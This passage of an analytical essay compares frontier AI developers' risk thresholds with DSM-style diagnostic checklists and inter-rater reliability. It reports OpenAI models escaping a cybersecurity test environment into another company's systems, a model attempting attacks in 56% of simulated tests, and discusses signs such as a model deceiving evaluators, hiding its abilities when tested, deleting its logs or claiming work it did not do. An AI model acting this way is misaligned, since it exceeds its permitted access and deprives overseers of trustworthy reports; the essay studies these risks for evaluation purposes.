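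Two weeks later, on 2 April, Anthropic rewrote its policy to define the threshold as a doubling in the pace of AI progress. The first wording, about compressing two years of progress into one, could mean either that AI capabilities were improving twice as fast or that researchers were twice as productive. Anthropic chose the first meaning. In the five weeks between the two versions, readers could have disagreed about whether evidence that researchers had become twice as productive met the threshold.

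In its February Risk Report, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "very low", though the signs were already mixed. Opus 4.6 could do long software tasks well, but the company thought it was far from able to automate research fully. Anthropic also hoped to develop new tests as the existing ones became saturated, meaning that models scored too well for the tests to distinguish between them.

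METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the unpublished evidence behind that rating: Anthropic's tests of AI research skills, its monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a survey of how its staff used the model. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its rating. It considered the survey weak evidence about the overall risk because of the sample size, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic framed them. METR's earlier research had also shown that people struggle to answer such surveys accurately. METR's other main objection was that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

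Over the following months, signs of acceleration came from the output of Anthropic's staff. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had from 2021 to 2025. In July, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that if each line of code was as good and as concise as before, an eightfold increase would mean that a researcher's total output had more than doubled under every economic model in the analysis. Kwa cautioned that others at METR disagreed.

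Another claim was that Claude Mythos, a later model, had made Anthropic's staff four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, this would mean Anthropic would be just as happy to give up AI altogether if every technical employee could instead work four times as fast, including in meetings and when thinking. The post describes a speed-up of that size as very unlikely. In any case, since April a productivity gain could not meet the threshold by itself.

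### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic published its next Risk Report on 14 August. By then, Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code for the company's products, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). An outside commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests had become saturated, and that the company rated the risk from automated research as "low" with noticeably less confidence than before.

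In the public version of the report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research a great deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic was less certain in a private version, where its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

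Both descriptions of 1.97 are true, but they give very different impressions. A threshold at exactly two encourages a company to report whether a number is above or below it, even when the measurement is far too imprecise to tell.

The delay mattered too. The commentator Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the evidence in the August report ended on 15 July. The trust with the power to request an outside review had not requested one, but METR reviewed the section on automated research anyway, as part of a larger investigation. In November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, even though it thought they might already have crossed the threshold. These judgments are compatible because the threshold is meant to give early warning, so a rule can correctly classify models as having crossed it when they are not yet very dangerous.

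### What METR found inside the company

METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

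The central measurement was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. METR estimated that the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of its competitors.

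The choice of models also had a large effect. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that adding Anthropic's recent internal models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Someone who looked only at the public models could still argue that there had been a single jump and no lasting change of pace. Outsiders who applied a published rule to published data might therefore have reached a different answer than the company did.

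Anthropic's threshold also requires a plausible link to automation. METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) adds that the researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. Lorica also warns that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may be a poor guide to messier work.

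Readers cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

By early November the main indicators were as follows.

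| Indicator | Finding | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of research tasks | The best ones were saturated | Could no longer rule the threshold out |
| Code shipped per engineer | Eight times the 2021–2025 level | Towards the threshold, though code is only part of research |
| Staff productivity | A claimed fourfold gain | Towards, but disputed |
| Growth of Anthropic's capability index | 1.9 times the earlier rate | Just short |
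| The same growth with all developers' models included | 1.4 times | Against |
| Cause of the acceleration | Perhaps 80% AI | Towards |
| Full replacement of researchers | "Far from" it in February | Against |

### How Anthropic decided

At the start of November, Anthropic told prospective investors in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, compared METR's published findings with Anthropic's policy and thought it already had. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation or see the unredacted version.

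On 10 November, Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Because its policy included the words "or expect", nobody had to decide whether 1.9, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, counted as double. People who disagreed about that could still agree that the company would probably pass two with its next models.

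Anthropic reached an answer sooner by relying on expectations than it would have by waiting for a clear measurement. But outsiders can't check an expectation the way they can check a test score, and a company with the same data and a more cautious forecast could honestly have said no. Measurement also may not get easier. On 20 November METR published another study, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Its title states its main conclusion, and it adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

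### OpenAI and cyberattacks

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their test environment and into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. One of them was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated "High" for cybersecurity, the level below "Critical". Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…* that several outside experts thought the models must already be Critical. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, said that a plain reading of OpenAI's policy supported this, since the models had worked on their own for a weekend and combined several previously unknown flaws.

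Johnson also saw how OpenAI could disagree. A model can qualify as Critical by finding and exploiting flaws "of all severity levels", and the flaws in the July attack may not have included the most severe. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network replied, in effect, that if such an attack did not qualify, OpenAI needed to explain what would. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the threshold and said it was reviewing the incident.

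In February, the same experts had argued with OpenAI about a rule containing an "and". They said the company had released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model with a High cybersecurity rating, without the safeguards against misalignment that its policy required. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to a model that also had long-range autonomy, which this one had not demonstrated. After the models in the July attack reportedly worked alone for days, Johnson argued that OpenAI could no longer use that defence. When a rule requires two signs, people who disagree about the outcome are likely to argue over whichever sign has the weaker evidence.

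OpenAI's next decision was about Astra, an upcoming model that had played no part in the July attack. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that, based on preliminary evaluations and expert assessments from the previous few days, it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and began to monitor all of the model's agentic work for risky actions. This may have been the first time a leading developer publicly slowed a model because of cybersecurity concerns, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

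Between the July attack and the doubts about Astra, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a major stage of training, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and held back its largest planned training run for longer. It estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work. A company will not accept such delays and expense for every false alarm, so it matters a great deal how many false alarms a rule produces.

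On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. Its evidence included:

- *A public benchmark.* Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. This pointed towards Critical, but OpenAI was worried about contamination, meaning that the model might have seen the answers during training.
- *A newer internal benchmark.* OpenAI built a replacement from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and along the way it discovered and used two flaws that nobody had known about.
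- *Expert-led assessments.* Working on a well-defended browser and operating system, Astra found unknown flaws and combined them into complete attacks.

OpenAI combined these results to reach its conclusion but did not say how much weight it gave each one. The expert-led assessments were probably decisive, since they came closest to what the threshold describes. OpenAI also tested how Astra behaves, as part of its separate case that the model was safe enough to release. In a simulation based on the July incident, GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. Those results did not affect the conclusion, because the cybersecurity threshold is about what a model can do.

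ExploitBench shows a problem with any list fixed in advance. If a perfect score on it had been one of the agreed signs, OpenAI would have had to count a result it distrusted or change the list after seeing the result. Building the replacement was similar to changing the list, and it improved the evidence. But a company that wanted to avoid a Critical rating could discard an inconvenient test in the same way.

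OpenAI described Astra as the first model it had designated as Critical, so it had not accepted the experts' view of the models in the July attack. A successful break-in at a real company had evidently not been enough for OpenAI to change those models' rating. It would also not have been enough under a rule requiring any two signs, unless another sign was present, because the rule would have given the break-in the same weight as a high benchmark score.

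### Google DeepMind: an alarm and an absence of acceleration

Google DeepMind publishes test results and plans for safeguards in safety reports on its most advanced Gemini models. Some of these models have crossed the company's alert threshold for cybersecurity. An alert only prompts a closer review, and DeepMind judged from that review that the models were still below the critical level. Outsiders therefore had to trust the reviewers' judgment.

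In October 2026 DeepMind considered whether AI was speeding up its own research and found no significant effect. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) describes mixed evidence. AI was writing most of DeepMind's production code, and one model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the company's long-term trend. But the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate overall, and about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

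DeepMind attributed Argon's score to more computing power and organisational investment. Like the exclusions in psychiatric criteria, this explanation depends on a judgment about causes, and some people at the company may not have shared it. In an interview that The News International reported in November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said that using AI to help build its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

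### What "any two of four" would have said about Anthropic

A worked example shows what a count might have added. Suppose that in February 2026 Anthropic had agreed to treat its automated-research threshold as met once any two of these four signs were present:

1. Its best tests of AI research skills are saturated.
2. Its engineers ship at least twice as much code as they did in 2021–2025.
3. Its capability index is growing at least twice as fast as before.
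4. Its models can fully replace its researchers.

This list is a made-up example. Neither Anthropic nor METR used such a rule, and anyone who writes a list afterwards already knows how the evidence turned out.

In February the count would have been one at most. Engineers may already have doubled their output, but the tests were still somewhat useful, and there was no sign of the other two. By 14 August the count would have been two, because the tests were saturated and engineers were shipping eight times as much code. Under the rule, the threshold would therefore have been met almost three months before Anthropic said it was. Outsiders could have worked this out from public information, without the private estimate of just below two.

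Counting would have given that answer without any measurement of how fast AI was progressing, which is what the threshold is about. Saturated tests show only that Anthropic needed harder tests, and engineers can ship eight times as much code without doing eight times as much research. The answer may still have been right, since METR later thought that the July models might already have crossed the threshold.

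If the sign about saturated tests is replaced by "an outside assessor finds that progress has roughly doubled", the count reaches two only on 5 November, when METR published its assessment. If the sign about code is also replaced, by "progress has at least doubled when all developers' models are included", the rule is never met, because METR's figure for that was 1.4.

| Signs on the list | February | August | November | When the rule is met |
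|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturated tests, code output, index doubled, full replacement | 0 or 1 | 2 | 2 | 14 August |
| Outside assessor, code output, index doubled, full replacement | 0 or 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 November |
| Outside assessor, all-developer figure, index doubled, full replacement | 0 | 0 | 1 | Not met |

A reasonable person could have proposed any of the three lists in February. All three use the same cut-off and the same facts about Anthropic, but depending on the list, Anthropic meets the cut-off as early as August or not at all.

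The wording of a single sign can matter as much as the choice of signs. If the third sign were worded "about twice as fast" instead of "at least twice", the index's 1.9 would probably satisfy it, and the last list would reach two points on 5 November. But METR's overall judgment rested partly on the same index, so one measurement would contribute to both points.

A list could also easily make the threshold look far more certain than it was. Suppose the four signs were that AI writes most of the company's code, that engineers ship twice as much of it, that staff say they are twice as productive, and that the research tests are saturated. By August, Anthropic would probably have met all four, mostly because its staff used Claude heavily for programming. Google DeepMind would also have met the first. One more sign, such as an enthusiastic staff survey, would have put it over the threshold while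 its own capability index was still rising at the usual rate.

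## Would two assessors reach the same verdict?

A checklist for AI models would serve much the same purpose as psychiatry's explicit criteria, which is to get assessors to agree. A developer, a regulator and an outside evaluator who apply the same three-of-six rule to a model should reach the same verdict. Psychiatrists have tested for decades whether their own criteria produce this agreement, and the results depend heavily on the diagnosis and on how researchers run the test.

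### Measuring agreement

The percentage of cases on which two assessors agree can be a very misleading measure of reliability. In an example from the University of York's *Measurement in Health and Disease*, two observers each answer "yes" for 20 of 100 subjects, and each observer's answers are unrelated to the other's. They still agree about 68 subjects, mostly because both usually say "no".

Researchers therefore usually measure inter-rater reliability, meaning how far assessors who judge the same case independently agree, with a statistic called *kappa*. Mad in America's *How Reliable is the DSM-5?* gives the formula, which in slightly different notation is

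κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the proportion of cases on which the assessors agree, and pₑ is the proportion on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 if they always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as they would by chance.

Suppose two assessors each judge 100 AI models. They both call 40 models dangerous and 50 safe, and each calls five models dangerous that the other calls safe. They therefore agree on 90% of the models. Since each assessor calls 45% of the models dangerous, they would agree on 0.45 × 0.45 + 0.55 × 0.55 = 50.5% by chance. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505), or about 0.80.

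Now suppose dangerous models are rare. Both assessors call the same two models dangerous and the same 88 safe. Each again calls five models dangerous that the other calls safe. They still agree on 90%, but each calls only 7% of the models dangerous. Chance agreement rises to 0.07 × 0.07 + 0.93 × 0.93 = 87%, and kappa falls to about 0.23.

This reflects a real difference between the examples, even though the assessors disagree about ten models in both. In the second example, the assessors flagged 12 models between them but agreed on only two of those. A company could truthfully report 90% agreement when its assessors hardly ever agreed on which models to hold back.

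The same thing happens with real patients. In *Reliability of ADDIS for diagnoses of substance use disorders*, 30 people twice went through a structured interview about alcohol and drugs. The two results matched for 28 people on alcohol and also for 28 on hallucinogens, but kappa was 0.72 for alcohol and only 0.31 for hallucinogens. For hallucinogens, all 28 had no diagnosis in either interview, and the other two people each got a diagnosis in at least one interview but not the same one in both.

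### Before and after explicit criteria

In *Reliability of Psychiatric Diagnoses* (Beck and colleagues, 1962), a study from before DSM-III, pairs of psychiatrists independently examined 153 patients and agreed on the specific diagnosis 54% of the time. They agreed 81% of the time when both were certain, so much of the disagreement was over patients whose diagnosis at least one psychiatrist doubted. *The Reliability of Psychiatric Diagnosis Revisited* (Aboraya, Rankin and colleagues, 2006) lists three other studies from the period, with agreement between about 50% and 63%.

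In 1974, Robert Spitzer, who later led DSM-III, and the statistician Joseph Fleiss used kappa, a measure of agreement, to reanalyse six studies of psychiatric diagnosis from 1956 to 1972. They considered agreement satisfactory for only three broad categories: intellectual disability, organic brain syndrome and alcoholism. Agreement was no better than fair for schizophrenia and poor for most of the rest. According to Mad in America, which is critical of mainstream psychiatry, kappa was key to Spitzer's argument that psychiatry had a reliability problem and that he knew how to fix it.

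A study by Ward and colleagues, which Aboraya and colleagues describe, suggested how much disagreement better criteria could prevent. Two psychiatrists interviewed each patient a few minutes apart, then met to work out why they had disagreed. They blamed inadequate diagnostic categories for 62.5% of their disagreements, their own inconsistency for 32.5%, and changes in the patient for 5%. If they were right, perfect criteria would still have left more than a third of the disagreements. The true share may be higher, since it is easier for psychiatrists to blame the manual than their own interviews.

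The DSM-III field trials seemed to show that explicit criteria made diagnoses reliable. When two clinicians interviewed the same patient separately, the overall kappa for the main psychiatric disorders was 0.66. Three decades later, *Standards for DSM-5 Reliability* (Spitzer, Williams and Endicott, 2012) still cited that figure as proof that clinicians in ordinary practice can reach a kappa of at least 0.6.

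The statistician Helena Kraemer and others working on DSM-5 replied that the early trials were too loose to prove this. The clinicians had chosen which patients to include, and the organisers had trusted them to judge independently and report every result. Both tend to inflate kappa. Only three diagnostic groups had 25 or more patients, and four of the perfect kappas of 1.00 came from three patients or fewer. Kraemer and her colleagues also called the overall figure "uninterpretable" because kappa varied so much between diagnoses.

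Kendell and Jablensky (2003), in *Distinguishing Between the Validity and Utility of Psychiatric Diagnoses*, concluded that explicit criteria had dramatically improved reliability, "at least in research settings" where clinicians used structured interviews. Aboraya and colleagues thought that agreement among practising clinicians was still poor. Both could be right, because some of the improvement credited to the criteria may have come from the interviews. Researchers adopted both at around the same time, and a structured interview makes clinicians ask every patient the same questions.

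### The DSM-5 field trials

The trials for DSM-5 were much stricter. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (Regier and colleagues, 2013) reports results from 11 academic centres. The researchers took patients as they came, including those with several disorders, and randomly assigned each to two clinicians. The clinicians interviewed the patient on separate occasions in their usual way, without knowing of any earlier diagnosis, and then filled in a computerised checklist of the criteria.

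The table gives a selection of the results for adults. Where more than one centre studied a diagnosis, the first figure pools them.

| Diagnosis | Kappa | Range across centres |
|---|---|---|
| Major neurocognitive disorder (dementia) | 0.78 | 0.75 to 0.80 |
| Post-traumatic stress disorder | 0.67 | 0.63 to 0.69 |
| Bipolar I disorder | 0.56 | 0.27 to 0.73 |
| Borderline personality disorder | 0.54 | 0.34 to 0.75 |
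| Schizophrenia | 0.46 | 0.39 to 0.50 |
| Alcohol use disorder | 0.40 | one centre |
| Major depressive disorder | 0.28 | 0.13 to 0.42 |
| Generalized anxiety disorder | 0.20 | one centre |
| Mixed anxiety-depressive disorder (proposed) | 0.00 | −0.04 to 0.19 |

Clinicians agreed poorly on depression, the standard example of a counting rule. At the Houston centre, both clinicians interviewed 57 patients who had entered the trial in the depression group because of an earlier diagnosis or their symptoms. For half of them, neither clinician diagnosed depression.

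Counting symptoms may not be what makes depression diagnoses unreliable, since alcohol use disorder is also diagnosed by a count, of at least two symptoms out of 11, and clinicians agreed on it somewhat more. Regier and colleagues attribute the low agreement on depression to how much depressed patients differ from one another and how often they have other disorders too. Suppose a traumatised veteran sleeps badly, can't concentrate and has lost interest in everything. One clinician might diagnose both post-traumatic stress disorder and depression, while another decides that post-traumatic stress disorder explains all of the symptoms. They would then disagree about depression even though they heard the same complaints and agreed on the other diagnosis.

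Assessors of AI risk could easily run into this problem. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, one assessor might have recorded it as a sign of dangerous hacking ability, another as a sign of misalignment, and a third as both. A developer with a separate checklist for each danger would need to say whether one incident can count toward two checklists.

Agreement also varied widely between centres. Clinicians at the Mayo Clinic reached a kappa of 0.73 for bipolar I disorder, while those in San Antonio reached 0.27 with the same criteria. Publishing a list evidently doesn't guarantee that two institutions will apply it equally consistently.

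### The same recording or a second interview

The design of the trials is a better explanation for the low figure than the wording of the criteria for depression, which had not changed since DSM-IV. In many earlier studies, the second clinician watched or listened to the first one's interview and gave a separate rating. *Psychiatric News* points out that this inflates agreement, because it leaves out the ways a patient may present differently on another day. It also leaves out differences in what the clinicians ask.

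*Method Matters* (Chmielewski et al., 2015) compared the two designs directly, using DSM-IV criteria and a structured interview. The average kappa was 0.80 when a second rater listened to a recording of the interview, but 0.47 when a different interviewer saw the patient separately. Patients' own reports of their symptoms changed little between the interviews, and those changes did not match the changes in diagnosis. Most of the disagreement therefore seems to have come from the interviewing rather than from changes in the patients' condition.

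More recent figures for structured interviews are higher. HealthDay's *Diagnostic interviews may not be reliable for behavioral health diagnoses* (2026) describes a meta-analysis by Xie and colleagues of 46 studies in which people took a structured interview twice. Kappa averaged 0.65 for mental disorders and 0.72 for substance use disorders, though the studies varied widely. Laura Duncan, the senior researcher, said structured interviews seem to work better for conditions with clearer behaviours or timelines than for those that rely on personal experience and interpretation.

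An AI developer can use the same two designs, either giving two graders the same transcripts of a model's behaviour or having two teams test the model from scratch. Graders of the same transcripts will probably agree more. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zheng et al., 2023) found that GPT-4 agreed with human raters more than 80% of the time about which of two chatbot answers was better, roughly as often as the humans agreed with one another. If chance agreement was about 50%, 80% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.6. But GPT-4 and the humans were judging the same answers, as in the first design, and they were judging which answer was better, not whether a model was dangerous.

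A regulator who wants to know whether another team would reach the same verdict needs the second design, in which each team writes its own prompts, builds its own tools and decides when to stop trying. AI assessors have the advantage of testing exact copies of a model, whereas a patient's condition may change between appointments. But the patients in the comparison of interview methods had hardly changed, and the interviewers still disagreed. Two teams could therefore disagree about identical copies if one was better at getting a model to show what it can do.

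### How much agreement is enough?

Kraemer and colleagues prepared readers for low figures before the DSM-5 results came out. By their account, a kappa above 0.8 would be "almost miraculous", 0.4 to 0.6 was a realistic goal, and 0.2 to 0.4 would be acceptable. They argued that psychiatry should not have to exceed the standards of the rest of medicine, and gave three examples of what happens when two doctors examine the same patient:

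- Doctors who look for anaemia by inspecting the lining of the eyelid reach kappas of 0.36 to 0.60.
- Doctors who diagnose skin infections in children reach 0.39 to 0.43.
- Doctors who carry out pelvic examinations by hand reach 0.07 to 0.26.

Spitzer and colleagues objected that these were examples of poor reliability, not standards to aim for. The skin-infection researchers had themselves called their result poor. Under Fleiss's convention, the usual one in psychiatric research, any kappa below 0.4 was also poor. When the DSM-5 team published its results in 2013, it labelled kappas of 0.20 to 0.39 "questionable" rather than "acceptable".

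Spitzer's side seems to have the stronger argument about standards. Doctors often disagree about anaemia when they judge it by looking at an eyelid, which is a good reason to order a blood test. The comparison does show that a modest kappa can be tolerable when a more accurate assessment follows. *The Initial Field Trials of DSM-5*, an editorial defending the trials, makes a similar point about depression. The clinicians had to diagnose patients from a single interview with little other information, whereas in practice they can see the patient again or talk to the family.

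How much agreement an AI checklist needs therefore depends on what happens after the result. If three ticks lead to another month of testing, a kappa of 0.4 might be enough. If they stop a training run that cost billions of dollars, or if fewer than three ticks let the developer release the model without further checks, 0.4 is far too low. The comparison with the eyelid is less reassuring than it looks, because neither depression nor misalignment has a comparable follow-up test.

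### What a tick leaves out

The Danish psychiatrist Josef Parnas doubts that agreement of this kind is worth what psychiatry gave up to get it. In *The Psychiatric Interview* (2013), Nordgaard, Sass and Parnas argue that the nature of an experience depends on the person's other experiences, way of speaking and life as a whole, so a symptom is not a self-contained object that a clinician can find and tick off. A patient who answers "yes" to "do you hear voices?" may be describing a hallucination, a vivid memory, or their own thoughts. A clinician learns which by letting the patient talk, and may not by reading out a fixed question and recording the answer. Two interviewers could therefore both record "hears voices" without either understanding what the patient experienced.

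The objection applies quite well to AI. Suppose one item on a list is "deletes logs of its own activity". A model might delete logs because a user asked it to free up disk space, because it learned from its training data that tidy programmers do so, or because it was hiding something. An assessor would tick the item in all three cases, but only the last would be a sign of misalignment. The assessor has to read what the model was doing for the hour beforehand to tell the cases apart.

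Psychiatrists did let context decide before 1980, though, and the result was the 54% agreement that Beck's group measured. A clinician who considers the whole person may see what their training has taught them to expect. The obvious compromise is to put the context into the item, for example "deletes logs of its own activity when nothing in its instructions calls for it". That wording excludes a model that deletes logs because the user wanted disk space, but not one that deletes them out of a habit of tidying up, and each added clause gives assessors something new to disagree about. I expect no wording to capture everything that an experienced reader of transcripts would notice.

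### DSM-style criteria for AI models

*Model Medicine* (Jeong, 2026) already sets out diagnostic criteria for five "syndromes" of AI models, in a format it credits to DSM-III. One is Deceptive Alignment Syndrome, in which a model behaves well during evaluation but pursues other aims in deployment. Another is Shell-Core Conflict Syndrome, in which a model's instructions conflict with the dispositions it acquired in training. For each syndrome, the paper lists features that must be present, features that add confidence, explanations the assessor must rule out, and harm to performance the assessor must demonstrate. Because some features are required, these criteria are closer to all-of-n rules than to a symptom count like the one for depression.

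Jeong writes that this structure "ensures" that two independent clinicians examining the same data would reach the same diagnosis. *Model Medicine* gives no measurement to support this, and at the time Jeong had applied the criteria to one case report. DSM-III had at least been tested in field trials, and the later trials showed how far agreement could fall short even with a well-established list.

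A companion paper, *M-CARE* (Jeong, 2026), adds a standard 13-part form for reporting a case and applies it to 20 cases. It gives no figure for agreement between assessors either. One research group documented all 20 cases, which Jeong lists as a limitation, and Jeong calls independent replication essential. None of the cases has reached the top level of evidence in Jeong's scheme, which requires another group to repeat a controlled experiment.

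Some of the cases suggest that assessors would disagree. In a simulated survival game, Mistral 7B, a small open model, had a survival rate of 95% when told to adopt one persona and 15% when told to adopt another. Jeong first classified this difference as a disorder, then used the same data to reclassify it as a trait with some vulnerabilities, because it had appeared only in a stress test. In another case, GPT-4o-mini looked healthy or unhealthy depending on whether the researchers analysed its actions or what it wrote.

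Jeong also worries about splitting one problem into several. Eight of the 20 cases come from one AI agent's self-reports, and they include four separate conditions: not asking for clarification, finishing tasks it should have dropped, promising work it didn't do, and sounding equally sure whether or not it had grounds. Jeong concedes that these may be facets of a single behavioural profile. On a checklist with a cut-off of three, one assessor could count them as four signs and another as one, and the two would reach opposite verdicts even though they described the agent's behaviour identically.

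### Agreeing on the signs and agreeing on the total

Two assessors can reach the same verdict and still disagree about the model. Under a three-of-six rule, both would call a model dangerous if one ticked only the three signs of hacking ability and the other only the three signs of deceit. They would want different safeguards, but a developer that measured agreement only on the verdict would miss this disagreement.

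More often, a small disagreement about the signs becomes a complete disagreement about the verdict. Suppose each assessor misjudges each sign 10% of the time, whether the sign is present or absent, and their mistakes are independent. They would then agree about any one sign 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). How often they agree on the verdict under a three-of-six rule depends on how many signs the model really has.

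| Signs really present | Chance that two assessors reach the same verdict |
|---|---|
| 0 | 97% |
| 1 | 86% |
| 2 | 59% |
| 3 | 67% |
| 4 | 92% |
| 5 | 98% |
| 6 | over 99% |

When a model has none of the six signs or all of them, one mistake can't change the verdict, so the verdict is more reliable than the judgment on any single sign. A mistake can change the verdict for a model with two or three signs, and assessors agree on those models only about 60% to 67% of the time. Beck's psychiatrists also agreed far more often about the patients they were sure of. Unfortunately, developers most need a rule for the models near the cut-off.

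These percentages assume that assessors judge each sign correctly nine times out of ten. They should do better than that on some AI indicators. Once a test has been run, assessors need only count to see whether a model solved at least 15 of 20 hacking problems, and Duncan's remark about clear behaviours suggests that such items would be the most reliable. Assessors would probably do worse on others, such as "AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the speed-up". A developer could check this at little expense by having two teams fill in the list separately, and could then publish the kappa for each item and for the verdict.

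A counting rule removes one source of disagreement. Under holistic judgment, two experts can accept all the same findings and still reach different verdicts because one gives more weight to a break-in and the other to a clean record in testing. A counting rule prevents this because the list fixes the weights in advance. But the experts can still disagree about whether each item is met. Anthropic and METR, for instance, could have looked at the same estimate of 1.97 and disagreed about whether to tick "progress has doubled".

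## Do two models with the same count pose the same danger?

Suppose two assessors agree about every sign on a list and find three of the six in each of two AI models. Both models get the same verdict, but they may have no sign in common. Psychiatrists have found that patients with the same diagnosis are usually more alike than the number of possible symptom combinations suggests. But people with the same number of symptoms can still be ill to very different degrees, and AI models with the same number of signs can probably pose very different degrees of danger.

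### How many ways there are to qualify

There are 126 ways to choose five symptoms from nine. Fellowes gives this figure for borderline personality disorder, which has a five-of-nine rule like the one for depression. Patients may also have more than five symptoms, so the full number of qualifying combinations is

126 + 84 + 36 + 9 + 1 = 256

The terms are the numbers of combinations with exactly five, six, seven, eight and nine symptoms. The depression rule also requires low mood or loss of interest. This excludes the 21 + 7 + 1 = 29 combinations of five or more symptoms drawn only from the other seven, leaving 256 − 29 = 227.

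The number is much larger for post-traumatic stress disorder, because its symptoms come in groups that each have their own minimum. DSM-5 requires at least one of five symptoms of reliving the trauma (31 ways), one of two symptoms of avoidance (3 ways), two of seven changes in mood and thinking (120 ways) and two of six symptoms of being on edge (57 ways). Multiplying these gives the total in the title of Galatzer-Levy and Bryant (2013), *636,120 Ways to Have Posttraumatic Stress Disorder*. The previous edition allowed 79,794 combinations, about an eighth as many. The revision was meant to capture more of the ways people react to trauma, but Galatzer-Levy and Bryant object that it made the category more amorphous.

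How much must two qualifying cases have in common? If each has exactly k of n signs, they have 2k signs between them. When 2k is larger than n, some signs must appear twice, so the smallest possible overlap is

max(0, 2k − n)

For a five-of-nine rule, this is one. With a cut-off at or below half the list, two cases can qualify without sharing anything.

| Rule | Qualifying combinations | Fewest signs two cases can share |
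|---|---|---|
| Depression (5 of 9, including a core symptom) | 227 | 1 |
| Alcohol use disorder (2 of 11) | 2,036 | 0 |
| Any 3 of 6 | 42 | 0 |
| Any 4 of 6 | 22 | 2 |
| Any 3 of 10 | 968 | 0 |

The last row matters for AI because developers will want to add signs as they learn about new dangers. If a developer adds four signs to a three-of-six list and leaves the cut-off at three, the number of qualifying combinations rises from 42 to 968.

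*On the mathematical coherence of psychiatric diagnostic categories* (Olbert, 2014) applied a general framework for such calculations to 18 diagnoses and found that in most of them, two people with the same diagnosis could have no symptoms in common. *Heterogeneity in psychiatric diagnostic classification* (Allsopp, Read and colleagues, 2019) reports that this is true of 58.3% of the DSM-5 diagnoses that Olbert's group analysed. It quotes the psychologist Don Bannister, who complained in 1968 that such categories are "logically too primitive for scientific use".

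Olbert also looked at real patients. Pairs with depression or post-traumatic stress disorder typically shared about three-fifths of their symptoms, but some pairs shared none. The formula for depression guarantees that any two patients meet at least one criterion in common, but they can still have no symptoms in common, probably because some criteria combine opposites. For example, a patient who sleeps four hours a night and one who sleeps fourteen both meet the criterion for disturbed sleep.

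An AI checklist could easily contain an item that covers very different problems. "Behaves differently when it recognises a test" would be true of a model that hides its hacking ability from testers, and also of a model that works harder in tests than in ordinary use.

### Which combinations occur

These calculations treat every combination as equally important, however rare it is. Spiller, Duek and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Structure in Mental Disorder Presentations*, asked how often each one occurs. They first simulated a disorder with five symptoms, at least two of which were needed for a diagnosis. They generated 100 samples of 500 patients, with symptoms that tended to occur together. A few combinations were very common and most were rare.

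They then found the same pattern in data on 155,474 people, most of them patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. National Elf Service's *The many faces of mental disorders* gives the details:

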